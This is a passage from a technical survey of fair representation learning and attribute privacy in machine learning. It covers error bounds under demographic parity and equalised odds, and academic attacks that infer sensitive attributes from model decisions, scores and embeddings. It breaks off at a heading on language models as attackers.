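1. Within a group, each mismatch between the number of approvals and the number of people who repay requires at least one error. The group's error rate is therefore at least |base rate − approval rate|.
2. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate, r.
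3. In the lending population, Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |0.6 − r| + |0.3 − r|, and this is never less than 0.30, whatever r is.

With r = 0.45, the lender has to refuse at least 75 of the 300 people in group 0 who would repay, and approve at least 75 people in group 1 who would default, so each group has an error rate of at least 15%. With r = 0.6, group 0 could have no errors, but group 1 would have an error rate of at least 30%. The minimum total is the same for any r between 0.3 and 0.6, so the choice of r only decides how the errors are divided between the groups. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also stresses this consequence, because base rates can differ widely in areas such as criminal justice.

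The bound is a minimum, and a lender can do much worse. The lender who approves 225 people who are certain to repay in group 0 and 225 random people in group 1 has error rates of 0.15 and 0.48, which add up to 0.63.

Because the theorem adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, overall accuracy can be high even when one group's error rate is also high. If group 1 made up 5% of applicants, a lender could approve 60% of each group, make no errors in group 0 and make errors on 30% of group 1, yet have an overall error rate of only 1.5%.

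When parity holds only approximately, the parity gap reduces the minimum one for one:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ base-rate difference − parity gap

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. They trained one network without an adversary and four with one, at increasing weights. The last column below subtracts each parity gap from 0.197:

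| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Err₀ + Err₁ | Parity gap | Minimum for Err₀ + Err₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Errors rise as the gap shrinks, which Zhao and Gordon count as agreement with their theory. This is a weak test because the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275, above the 0.197 minimum for exact parity, so the theorem didn't require more errors. Raising the weight to 5 cut the gap by more than four fifths and increased the overall error by only 0.9 percentage points, presumably because the network could redistribute mistakes it was already making. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly changed the gap. This increase came from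 excessive training pressure rather than from any limit set by the theorem.

Parity therefore reduces accuracy most when the lender's predictions are most accurate. A lender whose predictions are all correct has to introduce all 150 errors on purpose, while a lender with a poor model may be able to satisfy parity with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The cost of hiding the attribute

Zhao and colleagues bound the same sum for privacy, using the inference advantage (Adv), which here covers every possible attacker. Their bound also needs the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the average KL divergence of the two from their midpoint. Applied to Y in the two groups, with midpoint 45%, it is

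JS = H(45%) − ½[H(60%) + H(30%)] = 0.993 − 0.926 = 0.067 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of an outcome with probability p. This is the same number as I(S;Y), because the groups are equally large. The theorem states that, provided Adv is no greater than JS,

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½(√JS − √Adv)²

With perfect hiding, Adv = 0 and the minimum is 0.067/2, or about 0.03. Zhao and Gordon's minimum for the same 1,000 people is 0.30. Hiding S from every attacker is a stronger requirement than equalising approval rates, so it would be very odd if it reduced accuracy by only a tenth as much, as a comparison of the two papers might suggest.

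The stricter figure applies to both. Perfect hiding makes Z independent of S, so every decision computed from Z satisfies demographic parity, and its error rates must add up to at least 0.30. The figure of 0.03 is a correct minimum but far too low to be informative, because its proof measures the difference between groups with a divergence that shrinks roughly with the square of a small difference in rates. Combining the square roots of the error rates then lowers the bound by another factor of two.

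Imperfect hiding sets a minimum too, because a bank's parity gap can't exceed Adv:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ base-rate difference − Adv

Zhao and Gordon prove this in terms of the total variation distance between the groups' representations, and the proof by Zhao and colleagues shows that this distance equals Adv when attackers can use any classifier. For the lending population, the two bounds compare as follows:

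| Inference advantage | Minimum from the base-rate difference | Minimum from Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Does not apply |

The Jensen–Shannon bound of Zhao and colleagues is never stronger than the base-rate bound on other data either. When Adv is at most JS, (√JS − √Adv)² is at most JS − Adv, and JS is at most the base-rate difference. The Jensen–Shannon bound is therefore at most half the base-rate bound, so there is no reason to use it for two groups and a yes-or-no target.

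Whether an encoder can reach 0.30 depends on its input X. If X reveals both S and Y, the encoder can output the lender's best decision at r = 0.45, which hides S perfectly and has error rates that add up to 0.30. If X is Y alone, hiding S perfectly leaves only noise. The lender's best option is then to refuse everyone, with error rates of 60% and 30%, which add up to 0.90. An encoder that can tell the groups apart can therefore hide S perfectly with a third of the total error.

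The bound also shows how much accuracy a data owner can lose by hiding S without knowing the later tasks. For each task, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the groups in how common the positive outcome is. Hiding whether the shopper is over 55 need not reduce accuracy on a target that is equally common in both age groups. It must reduce accuracy on a target such as whether she wears reading glasses, if that is otherwise predictable. When the target is S itself, the two error rates must add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

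### Why equalised odds can cost nothing

A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, so the minimum for Err₀ + Err₁ under that criterion is zero instead of 0.30. A perfect predictor also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that representations with the same distribution in both groups help to achieve accuracy parity, provided the best decision rule is nearly the same in each group and the outcomes are not too noisy. In their Adult experiment, however, the difference in error rates only fell from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 with the adversary at its highest weight.

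Equalised odds can still reduce accuracy when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the lender predicts group 0 perfectly, but in group 1 can at best approve 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. The error rates are 0% and 13%. To equalise the odds, the lender has to make group 0's decisions as unreliable as group 1's, which raises group 0's error rate to 16% and the sum of the two rates from 0.13 to 0.29. That is close to the minimum of 0.30 under parity. Better data on group 1 would reduce this loss of accuracy, but no improvement in the data would lower the minimum under parity.

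The fairness bottleneck needs a different objective to take advantage of this, because it penalises I(S;Z), which corresponds to parity. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that reducing I(S;Z) need not reduce I(S;Z|Y), the quantity that matters for equalised odds. The lender who approves random people in group 1 is an example, with I(S;Z) = 0 and very unequal error rates. They suggest replacing the first with the second:

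minimise I(S;Z|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y), subject to I(Y;Z|S) ≥ r

A copy of Y incurs neither penalty, but it still reveals something about the group. The inequality for imperfect hiding implies that any representation of the lending population that allows error-free decisions must give an attacker an advantage of at least 0.30.

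## When fairness protects the attribute and when it does not

An encoder that makes Z independent of S gives the lender fairness and the shopper privacy, because any decision based only on Z then satisfies demographic parity and Z contains no information about S. A parity gap of zero doesn't guarantee this independence. It shows only that one decision rule treats the groups alike, and another rule applied to Z could still reveal information about S.

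Z can contain S in a part that the bank's decision doesn't use, such as the hidden unit that recorded the applicant's sex. The parity gap can then be 0 even though the inference advantage is 1.

An auditor could find that leak by checking each part of Z separately, but the same check can miss other leaks. Suppose the encoder tosses a coin for each applicant, records the result as 0 or 1, and then records whether the result matches the applicant's group number. Each record on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so any decision that uses only one of them satisfies parity, but the two together reveal every applicant's group.

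### An attacker who sees only the decision

Fairness training can still protect S if outsiders never see Z. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) argue that fairness and attribute privacy align in this setting. Their attacker sees a model's output for a person but nothing inside the model, and uses records of other people whose S is known to learn how outputs differ between groups.

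If the output is just "approve" or "refuse", the attacker has only four fixed strategies. Naming the same group every time, whichever group it is, has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Naming group 0 for approvals and group 1 for refusals has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + g), where g is group 0's approval rate minus group 1's. The reverse strategy has ½(1 − g). The best attack therefore has

balanced accuracy = ½(1 + parity gap)

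This is the earlier formula (1 + Adv)/2 for the case where the attacker sees only a single yes-or-no decision. When the parity gap is zero, an attacker who sees only that decision can't do better than guessing, whatever the data or the model.

A score can reveal more than the decision made from it. Suppose a lender's scores are 0.9 or 0.1 in group 0 and 0.8 or 0.2 in group 1, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, which is 45% of each group. An applicant's decision then gives no information about their group, but their score identifies it with certainty. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that attacks that infer the group from scores are limited to 50% exactly when the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

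They tested this on four datasets: the 1994 US census, COMPAS, a survey of 15,830 patients (MEPS) and 8,212 photographs of faces (LFW). Earlier attacks had often failed because one group was much larger than the other, so the attack model rarely named the smaller group. Aalmoes and colleagues let the attacker move the cut-off between the groups, which helped in most cases. Before any fairness training, the attacks had these balanced accuracies:

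| Dataset and target | Race, from decision | Sex, from decision | Race, from score | Sex, from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high income | 56% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 62% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| MEPS: heavy use of medical care | 53% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| LFW: aged over 35 | 61% | 78% | 61% | 79% |

They then trained for parity in two ways, using the reduction method of Agarwal and colleagues for decisions and an adversary for scores. Both brought the attacks down to about 50%. Some attacks fell slightly below that, because when almost no gap is left, the strategy that works best on the attacker's own records can be the wrong one for new people. The protection also held in a test where the model was trained on Alabama census data and the attacker's records came from other states.

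Aalmoes and colleagues say this privacy requires no loss of accuracy beyond what fairness already causes. With the reduction method, that loss was 15% on the census data and 5% on MEPS. The census figure is suspiciously high. Models for this task usually reach about 85% accuracy, and a model that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 75% of the time and satisfies parity exactly. A 15% loss would leave the fair model below that, so much of the loss probably came from how the training went rather than from parity itself. It is also a lot of accuracy to lose for privacy alone, since the attacks on the census decisions had started at only 56% and 58%.

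In an earlier paper, *DIKAIOS*, the same team (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) was less optimistic. They used similar attacks to audit the same two kinds of fairness training and found that the privacy risk varied greatly with the proportions of the groups in the data. They call this unpredictability an important limitation. The finding is consistent with the formula, which depends on the parity gap among the people under attack, not the gap the model reached in training. Small samples are one likely reason for the variation. With only 100 people in the smaller group, chance alone can move an approval rate of 50% by about 10 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points allows an attack to reach a balanced accuracy of 55%.

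Common fairness standards also allow some gap between groups. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", the lower group's rate must be at least 80% of the higher group's. Approval rates of 50% and 40% meet this standard, but if the groups are the same size, an attacker who sees only the decision can still guess a person's group correctly 55% of the time.

### Equalised odds still reveals the base rates

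The perfect predictor for the population of 1,000 satisfies equalised odds, but its decisions are a copy of Y and so allow an attacker a balanced accuracy of 65%. More generally, when equalised odds holds, the best attack on the decision has

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (difference in base rates) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

if the model is better than chance. The lender who approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not allows 60.5%. Improving the predictions increases the leak, and only a model that predicts no better than chance removes it.

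Aalmoes and colleagues also prove that equalised odds keeps an attacker from inferring the sensitive attribute S better than chance only if the label Y is independent of S or the prediction Ŷ is independent of Y. Neither is likely in practice. In three of their datasets, base rates differed between groups by 0.05 to 0.27, so an attacker who saw a perfect predictor's outputs could infer S with a balanced accuracy of 52.5% to 63.5%.

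They conclude that equalised odds reduces the risk without removing it. The size of the reduction depends on the data. The parity gaps that Parikh and colleagues measured imply that training for the odds condition lowered the best attack on the decision from 70% to 58.5% on Adult, but only from 65% to 63.5% on the Dutch census.

### How the answer depends on access

Zhao and colleagues treat fairness and attribute obfuscation as different goals, while Aalmoes and colleagues claim that they align. Both are right for the attacker they assume. Aalmoes and colleagues give the attacker one model's output, and Zhao and colleagues give the attacker Z.

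| What the attacker sees | What keeps the attacker from learning about S |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no decision | Demographic parity |
| One model's score | The same distribution of scores in both groups |
| A decision and the true outcome Y | Equalised odds stops the decision from adding to what Y already reveals |
| The representation Z | Z independent of S |
| Outputs of several models | All the outputs, taken together, independent of S |

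The third row reverses the ranking of the two fairness definitions. Someone who already knows who repaid learns nothing more about S from decisions that satisfy equalised odds, but can learn a lot from decisions that satisfy parity. The lender who approved sure repayers in group 0 and random applicants in group 1 had no parity gap, yet exposed about 158 people to anyone who knew the outcomes.

A bank that sends out only letters of approval or refusal is in the first row. A credit bureau that passes representations to banks is in the fourth, and so is a shopper whose encoded purchase history goes to an advertiser. In these last two cases, a small parity gap in one model is weak evidence of what the recipient can infer.

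### Fair representations that reveal the group

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues measured fairness and privacy on the same representations. On the Adult dataset, they tested learned fair representations, a clustering method that Edwards and Storkey had also compared against their own. A logistic regression predicting income from this representation had a parity gap of only 0.07. Yet a random forest identified people's sex from the same representation with 98% accuracy, while always guessing the larger group would be right 67% of the time. With the representation from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' own fairness method, accuracy at identifying sex was 62%.

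They repeated the test on COMPAS, where S was whether the defendant was African American and the majority share was 51%. They also attacked two variational autoencoders, one that other researchers had designed for fairness and one designed for privacy. Ranges cover different settings of each method:

| Representation | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy of random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 51% | 99% |
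| Variational fair autoencoder | 45–59% | 96–100% |
| Privacy-preserving variational autoencoder | 46–62% | 96–99% |
| Their privacy method | 54–60% | 52–56% |
| Their fairness method | 59% | 52% |

Learned fair representations protect the sensitive attribute better than both of the paper's two methods when the attacker uses logistic regression, but worse when the attacker uses a random forest. This is probably because they equalise the groups' average cluster memberships, which stops linear attackers but not others.

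The autoencoder designed for privacy leaked as badly as the one designed for fairness. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to the encoders receiving S as an input, which can put information about S into Z that X never contained. Their own encoder receives only X. On Adult, the two autoencoders leaked an estimated 0.28 to 0.63 bits, compared with 0.01 to 0.08 for their privacy method.

### Comparing a model before and after fairness training

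Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, attacked image classifiers before and after fairness training. They deliberately biased the original classifiers by training them on nine photographs of one gender for every one of the other. They then applied a fairness method that blends training examples from the two groups. The classifiers were trained to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and race in two other face collections.

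One attacker saw the classifier's scores. Another saw the embedding, the output of the layer just before the final classification layers, which is a representation Z. Both tried to infer gender, and the test photographs were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%:

| What the attacker sees | CelebA | UTKFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, biased model | 56.5% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| Score, fair model | 47.5% | 57.0% | 49.6% |
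| Scores, both models | 75.2% | 77.3% | 53.4% |
| Embedding, biased model | 83.4% | 84.5% | 68.3% |
| Embedding, fair model | 82.9% | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| Embeddings, both models | 87.6% | 85.9% | 73.6% |

(One passage in the paper gives the embedding figures as results for scores. The table here follows the paper's own tables.)

The scores behaved roughly as Aalmoes and colleagues would predict, although the UTKFace scores stayed well above 50%. The embeddings hardly changed. Fairness training changed how the classifier used its information about gender but removed almost none of that information.

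An attacker who has scores from both models is much better at inferring a person's group than one who has only the fair model's scores. Fairness training raises the scores of some groups and lowers those of others, so the change in a person's score can reveal their group even if neither score does so alone, as in the coin example.

An attacker could plausibly get both scores. For example, a company might release a biased model, receive complaints and replace it with a fairer one, while someone keeps the old scores. Tian and colleagues suggest releasing only the decision, rounding the scores or never exposing the two models together. They also trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.85, which cut the combined attack on CelebA scores from 75.2% to 57.3% and on embeddings from 87.6% to 67.1%. The noise also lowered the classifier's accuracy on its own task.

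The same study covers membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Chang and Shokri had earlier found, mostly with decision trees, that fairness training made this easier. On CelebA, Tian and colleagues found instead that it reduced the accuracy of an attacker with one model from 59.8% to 53.2%. An attacker with both models reached 60.6%, only 0.8 points above the original accuracy, so comparing models threatens the attribute much more than it threatens membership.

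### Reconstructing the training data

Knowing that a model is fair can itself help an attacker. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, consider someone who wants to recover S for everyone in a model's training data. This attacker already knows all the other columns, the outcomes and the model's predictions, and knows that the model satisfies some fairness definition to within a tolerance. The attack has three steps:

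1. Train a random forest on other people's records, where S is known. Use it to guess S for each person in the training data, with a confidence for each guess.
2. Calculate the model's approval rates in the guessed groups. If they differ by more than the fairness definition allows, some guesses must be wrong.
3. Change guesses until the rates comply, at the lowest total cost. Changing a confident guess costs more than changing an uncertain one.

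Suppose the attacker's guesses put 500 people in each group, with approval rates of 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, but the lender has announced that it satisfies parity. The attacker could move 75 approved people from group 0 to group 1 and 75 refused people from group 1 to group 0, which brings both rates to 45%. Of the combinations that equalize the rates, the attacker picks the one that changes the least confident guesses. This is the reverse of ordinary fairness training, which adjusts the predictions to fit the known groups.

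When the model satisfied parity, the correction improved the guesses on all three datasets, averaged over 100 runs:

| Dataset | S | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Texas health insurance | Age | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Texas incomes | Race | 71.5% | 76.4% |

In separate experiments with the reduction method, the attacker's gain grew as the fairness tolerance became stricter, reaching about 6 percentage points. Under equal opportunity, the gain was less than half a percentage point, because that constraint applies only to people with Y = 1, who were a minority.

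Most of the attacker's success comes from the other columns, which already gave 81% on Adult. But the extra few points come only from knowing that the model is fair, since the initial guesses used the same predictions. Aalmoes and colleagues set this attack aside, arguing that an attacker would rarely know how the model was trained. Ferry and colleagues had tested that objection with an attacker who measured the model's gaps on other records and assumed it had been trained for whichever fairness definition it came closest to satisfying. This still gave 85.6% on Adult.

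Any accurate statistic about S narrows down who belongs to which group, so fairness is not really the cause of this leak. A lender that announced a parity gap of 21 points would give the attacker the same kind of constraint, and Ferry and colleagues note that an exact figure would be even more useful than an upper limit. They argue that differential privacy in training would not stop the correction step, because that step uses only group totals.

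### Inferring the make-up of the training data

In another attack, called distribution inference, the attacker tries to learn something about the whole training set, such as whether it contained mostly men. Aalmoes and colleagues cite earlier work in which fairness training made this easier. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) reports that fairness training can make it harder when equalised odds is the fairness condition.

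The argument considers people with the same outcome y. If the model approves a share p₀ of those in group 0 and p₁ of those in group 1, and group 1 makes up a share a of them, the overall approval rate is

p₀ + a(p₁ − p₀)

Changing the mix of groups changes this rate only if p₁ differs from p₀, and under equalised odds it doesn't. Averaging over outcomes gives the claimed limit:

attacker's advantage ≤ odds gap × W

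where the odds gap is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, and W measures how much the mix of groups differs between the two candidate training sets. W is 1 if one set is all men and the other all women.

This limits how differently one model treats two populations, but the attacker wants to know which population the model was trained on. Suppose models trained on men approve 80% of repayers in both groups, models trained on women approve 90% in both groups, and each model has the same false-positive rate for both groups. Every model satisfies equalised odds, so the limit is zero, but anyone who knows the two percentages can tell which data a model was trained on. The proof also assumes that both populations have the same base rate.

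The experiments can be judged separately, however. Naidu trained a model on one group, then trained it further on the other group plus a sample of the first, with a penalty on the odds gap. The attacker compared the model's accuracy on the two groups, and Naidu counted a difference below 10 percentage points as undetectable.

| Dataset | S | Accuracy difference before | Accuracy difference after |
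|---|---|---|---|
| California incomes | Sex | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| California incomes | Race | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| German credit | Sex | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| UTKFace | Race | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Online biographies | Sex | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| COMPAS | Race | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The improvement on the income data is large. But the final models have trained on both groups, which would probably reduce the difference even without a fairness penalty. Naidu credits the penalty because of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't settle whether the penalty caused the improvement. Naidu also did not test attackers who train a classifier to recognise differences between models, and those are the attackers who could exploit the 80% and 90% figures in the example above.

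### Using privacy noise to obtain fairness

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy for Fairness*, start from the privacy side. They pass the encoder's output through a randomiser that satisfies local differential privacy, so that any output is at most e^ε times as likely for one person as for another. They prove that the noisy representation then satisfies

I(X;Z) ≤ ε

where information is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The proof is short. The overall probability of an output is an average over people, so it can't be less than e^(−ε) times its probability for any one person. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore at most ε, and I(X;Z) is the average of that logarithm.

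The encoder then learns to maximise I(X;Z|S) while keeping enough information about Y. By the chain rule, the leak I(S;Z) is at most ε − I(X;Z|S). The method is attractive because it needs no adversary and the same noise gives both guarantees.

For a sensitive attribute S with two values, this limit is often uninformative. At ε = 1 it starts from 1.44 bits, but at most 1 bit about S can leak. A tighter calculation shows that I(X;Z) can't exceed ε²/8 nats, which is 0.18 bits at ε = 1, so the encoder can subtract no more than that and the limit stays above 1 bit. The tighter calculation gives a better guarantee, since it caps the leak about S at 0.18 bits whatever the encoder does.

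The definition of local differential privacy also limits the inference advantage directly:

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

Every later decision has a parity gap no larger than this. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, and keeping it to 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on which attribute the attacker wants, so it applies equally to Y. If a bank used only Z at ε = 0.1, its approval rate for people who would repay could be at most 5 percentage points higher than its rate for people who would default. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their theorem also caps the information about Y at ε. Training the encoder to leave out S makes better use of weak noise, but fairness then depends on how well the training worked rather than on the noise.

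## What later attackers recover from censored representations

Protection that depends on how well the training worked needs to be tested with an attacker that played no part in that training. The training adversary's failure to predict S is weak evidence that Z contains no information about S, because that adversary is only one kind of model and has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step. A later attacker works on a finished encoder and can train for as long as they like, try many kinds of model and keep the best.

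The standard test imitates this situation by freezing the encoder and training a new attacker on its output, as *AnonyNoise* (2024) does for recordings from event cameras. Researchers who run such tests often call the removal of S "censoring".

### Censored and uncensored layers

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained networks for simple tasks and then attacked the output of the last hidden layer. Their attackers could run their own records through the encoder and had labels for the sensitive attribute S on a set half the size of the training data. Each attacker had the same design as the training adversary, so its only advantage was that it trained from scratch after the encoder had stopped changing.

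Some of the encoders had no censoring, and others trained against an adversary. A third kind added noise to Z and maximised I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z) − λI(S;Z), which penalises information about X in general and about S in particular. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Y | S | Guessing | No censoring | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Illness index above zero | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
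| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Twitter | Age | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| PIPA | Identity | Whether two faces come from one photograph | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

The "no censoring" column shows what Song and Shmatikov call overlearning, in which a network learns to recognise attributes that its task doesn't require. The association between the target Y and the sensitive attribute S explains little of this, since it was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the six datasets where they measured it.

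After adversarial training, attackers kept between 38% and 97% of their advantage over guessing on every dataset except PIPA. On PIPA they lost most of it, but accuracy on Y also fell from 77% to 52%. An earlier study by Qizhe Xie and colleagues reported much less leakage, but its attackers were logistic regressions, which are weaker than the adversary the encoder was trained against.

The information penalty did work on Places365. Knowing only whether a scene is indoors already doubles the chance of guessing its type, from 1.4% to 2.7%, so an attacker at 2.3% had learned no more than the target gives away. Accuracy on Y fell by only 1.6 points. (With 365 equally common scene types, a single guess would be right 0.3% of the time, so these figures presumably allow five guesses.)

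Giving the adversary more weight damaged the target task on FaceScrub and Twitter while attackers did almost as well as before, and on UTKFace and Yelp the attackers did better. With the information penalty, raising β reduced leakage by making Z keep less information about X overall, though high values could prevent the network from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight on S itself, prevented learning on three datasets without lowering the attackers' accuracy.

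Song and Shmatikov also strengthened the attack by adding a step that translates a censored representation into one closer to the features of a model trained to recognise S. Against encoders trained with an adversary, this raised accuracy in predicting race in UTKFace from 53% to 59%, close to the 62% reached without censoring. A translation computed from Z can't add information about S, so the original attack must have missed some of the information in Z. The extra step raised accuracy much less against encoders trained with the information penalty.

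Censoring can only remove differences that appear in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained four uncensored gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and attacked their representations of faces of four races. The attackers identified race 61% to 62% of the time, about as often as when the classifier was trained on all four races. Adversarial censoring could not have prevented this, because each classifier's training photographs showed only one race.

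Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers exposed to anyone who obtains the whole model. On FaceScrub, networks built on the third layer of such a model identified people about 6 points more accurately than networks trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Censoring the first layer at the same strength blocked this reuse but reduced accuracy at predicting gender by 45 points, to the level of guessing.

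### Why one-to-one layers cannot remove S

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give a theoretical reason why so much information survives. Suppose every layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, so that two different inputs always produce two different outputs. Then I(S;Z) = I(S;X) at every layer, for the following reason:

1. Each value of Z comes from exactly one value of X, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out X from Z.
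2. Knowing Z therefore leaves the same uncertainty about S as knowing X does: H(S|Z) = H(S|X).
3. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives I(S;Z) = I(S;X).

Training can then make S harder to find but can't remove it. Suppose Z is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 0.001 for everyone in group 1. A half-trained adversary may miss such a small difference, but an attacker who multiplies Z by 1,000 will find it.

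Cerrato and colleagues list several ways out, and each of them can hide the difference in this example:

- **Noise.** Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the inference advantage to about 0.0004, provided the attacker can't average many noisy copies of the same record.
- **Coarse quantisation.** Rounding Z to one decimal place gives 0 for both groups.
- **ReLU.** This common activation function outputs 0 for every negative input, so it merges the groups if both values are shifted below zero first.
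- **Finite precision.** The sigmoid function should give different outputs for 40 and 50, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. A network that pushes both groups that far therefore merges them.

The paper states the theorem for any deterministic network with a one-to-one activation function, even if its layers get narrower. That is too broad, because the weights can also merge inputs. A layer that outputs only the sum of two numbers loses their difference, and if S affected only the difference, the output contains no information about S. Linear erasure is also deterministic and permanently removes a direction from Z. The theorem holds when each layer, including its weights, is one-to-one. Otherwise, a deterministic network can remove S if training produces weights that cancel it.

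### Eight methods under automated attack

To measure how much S survives, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and census income data from Alaska and from Hawaii. They split each dataset at random 15 times and chose each method's settings by how well it predicted Y. Then they trained each method at 11 values of γ, from 0 (train only for the task) to 1 (train only to remove S). This took about 225,000 model fits.

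A further 110,000 fits went into the attackers. These came from AutoML, software that tries many types of model and many settings and keeps the best combination. The results fell into two groups:

| Method | How it tries to remove S | Attackers at high γ |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random yes-or-no hidden units and a penalty on I(S;Z) | Near guessing |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, with rounding in place of randomness | Near guessing |
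| Variational fair autoencoder | Noise and a kernel distance penalty | Near guessing |
| ICVAE | Noise and a bound on I(S;Z) | Near guessing |
| DebiasClassifier | An adversary, with gradient reversal | Often well above guessing |
| NVP | An invertible network that gathers S into one unit and sets it to zero | Often well above guessing |
| Deep Domain Confusion | A kernel distance penalty without noise | Often well above guessing |
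| Learned fair representations | Soft assignment to clusters | Often well above guessing |

DebiasClassifier most closely resembles the adversarial training used in most of the literature. On COMPAS, its decisions were fair at high γ, but its representations still revealed the defendant's ethnicity.

Cerrato and colleagues take these results to confirm their theorem. The results fit it, but they also tested DebiasClassifier with ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it didn't consistently remove S either. One-to-one layers are therefore not the whole explanation, and a weak adversary is probably part of it. The procedure for choosing settings ignored how well each method removed S, which may also have put some methods at a disadvantage.

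Noise doesn't guarantee that a representation hides S either. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had used a random forest to recover S from a variational fair autoencoder on COMPAS at least 96% of the time. The two teams used different settings, so whether this method hides S evidently depends on the tuning.

### Attackers that never train on the altered data

Many privacy evaluations use a much weaker attacker, one trained on the original data and then frozen. Suppose such an attacker has learned that a sensor reading averages 12 for men and 8 for women, and classifies anyone with a reading above 10 as a man. If an encoder adds 5 to every reading, the frozen attacker classifies nearly everyone as a man, and its balanced accuracy falls to about 50%. An attacker retrained on the altered readings moves the cut-off to 15 and does as well as before.

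Yang and Ardakanian (2025) test *CLOAK* mainly against frozen attackers. CLOAK runs on a user's device and replaces each stretch of sensor readings with a generated one, steering the new readings towards the same activity and away from the user's real gender. One test used MotionSense, a set of phone recordings of 24 people walking, jogging and using stairs. A frozen attacker identified gender 93.5% of the time from the original recordings, but its average accuracy on the altered ones was within 0.02 points of 50%. Accuracy in identifying the activity fell only from 97.5% to 97.2%.

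Yang and Ardakanian assume that the company receiving the data doesn't know whether the user has altered it, which is a reason to use a frozen attacker. But in the same paper, a rival method, MaSS, changed the recordings so much that a frozen activity classifier was right only 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four activities. After more training on the altered recordings, the classifier reached 80%. The altered recordings still contained plenty of information about the activity, and the same could be true of gender when a frozen attacker fails.

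Yang and Ardakanian ran the stronger test on CLOAK, for gender on MotionSense, by training attackers on the altered recordings with the true labels. These attackers reached 54% with the original type of network and 57% with a larger transformer. This is still good protection, although the frozen attacker's result had suggested no leak at all. The 54% attacker also scored only 54% on its own training examples. Yang and Ardakanian take this as a sign that little information about gender is left, but networks of this size can often memorise their training examples, so it might also mean that the attacker was badly trained. They report no retrained attackers for the rival methods, so the claim that CLOAK protects privacy better rests on frozen attackers.

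Retraining the attacker can make a much bigger difference. In *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (2020), the attackers trained on a fifth of the altered data, with gender labels. They recovered gender 98.8% of the time when the alteration was deterministic, and 93.7% of the time when it came from an autoencoder trained against an adversary. With random alterations, they recovered it 77.2% of the time, which fits Cerrato and colleagues' point about noise but is still a large leak.

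### Language models as attackers

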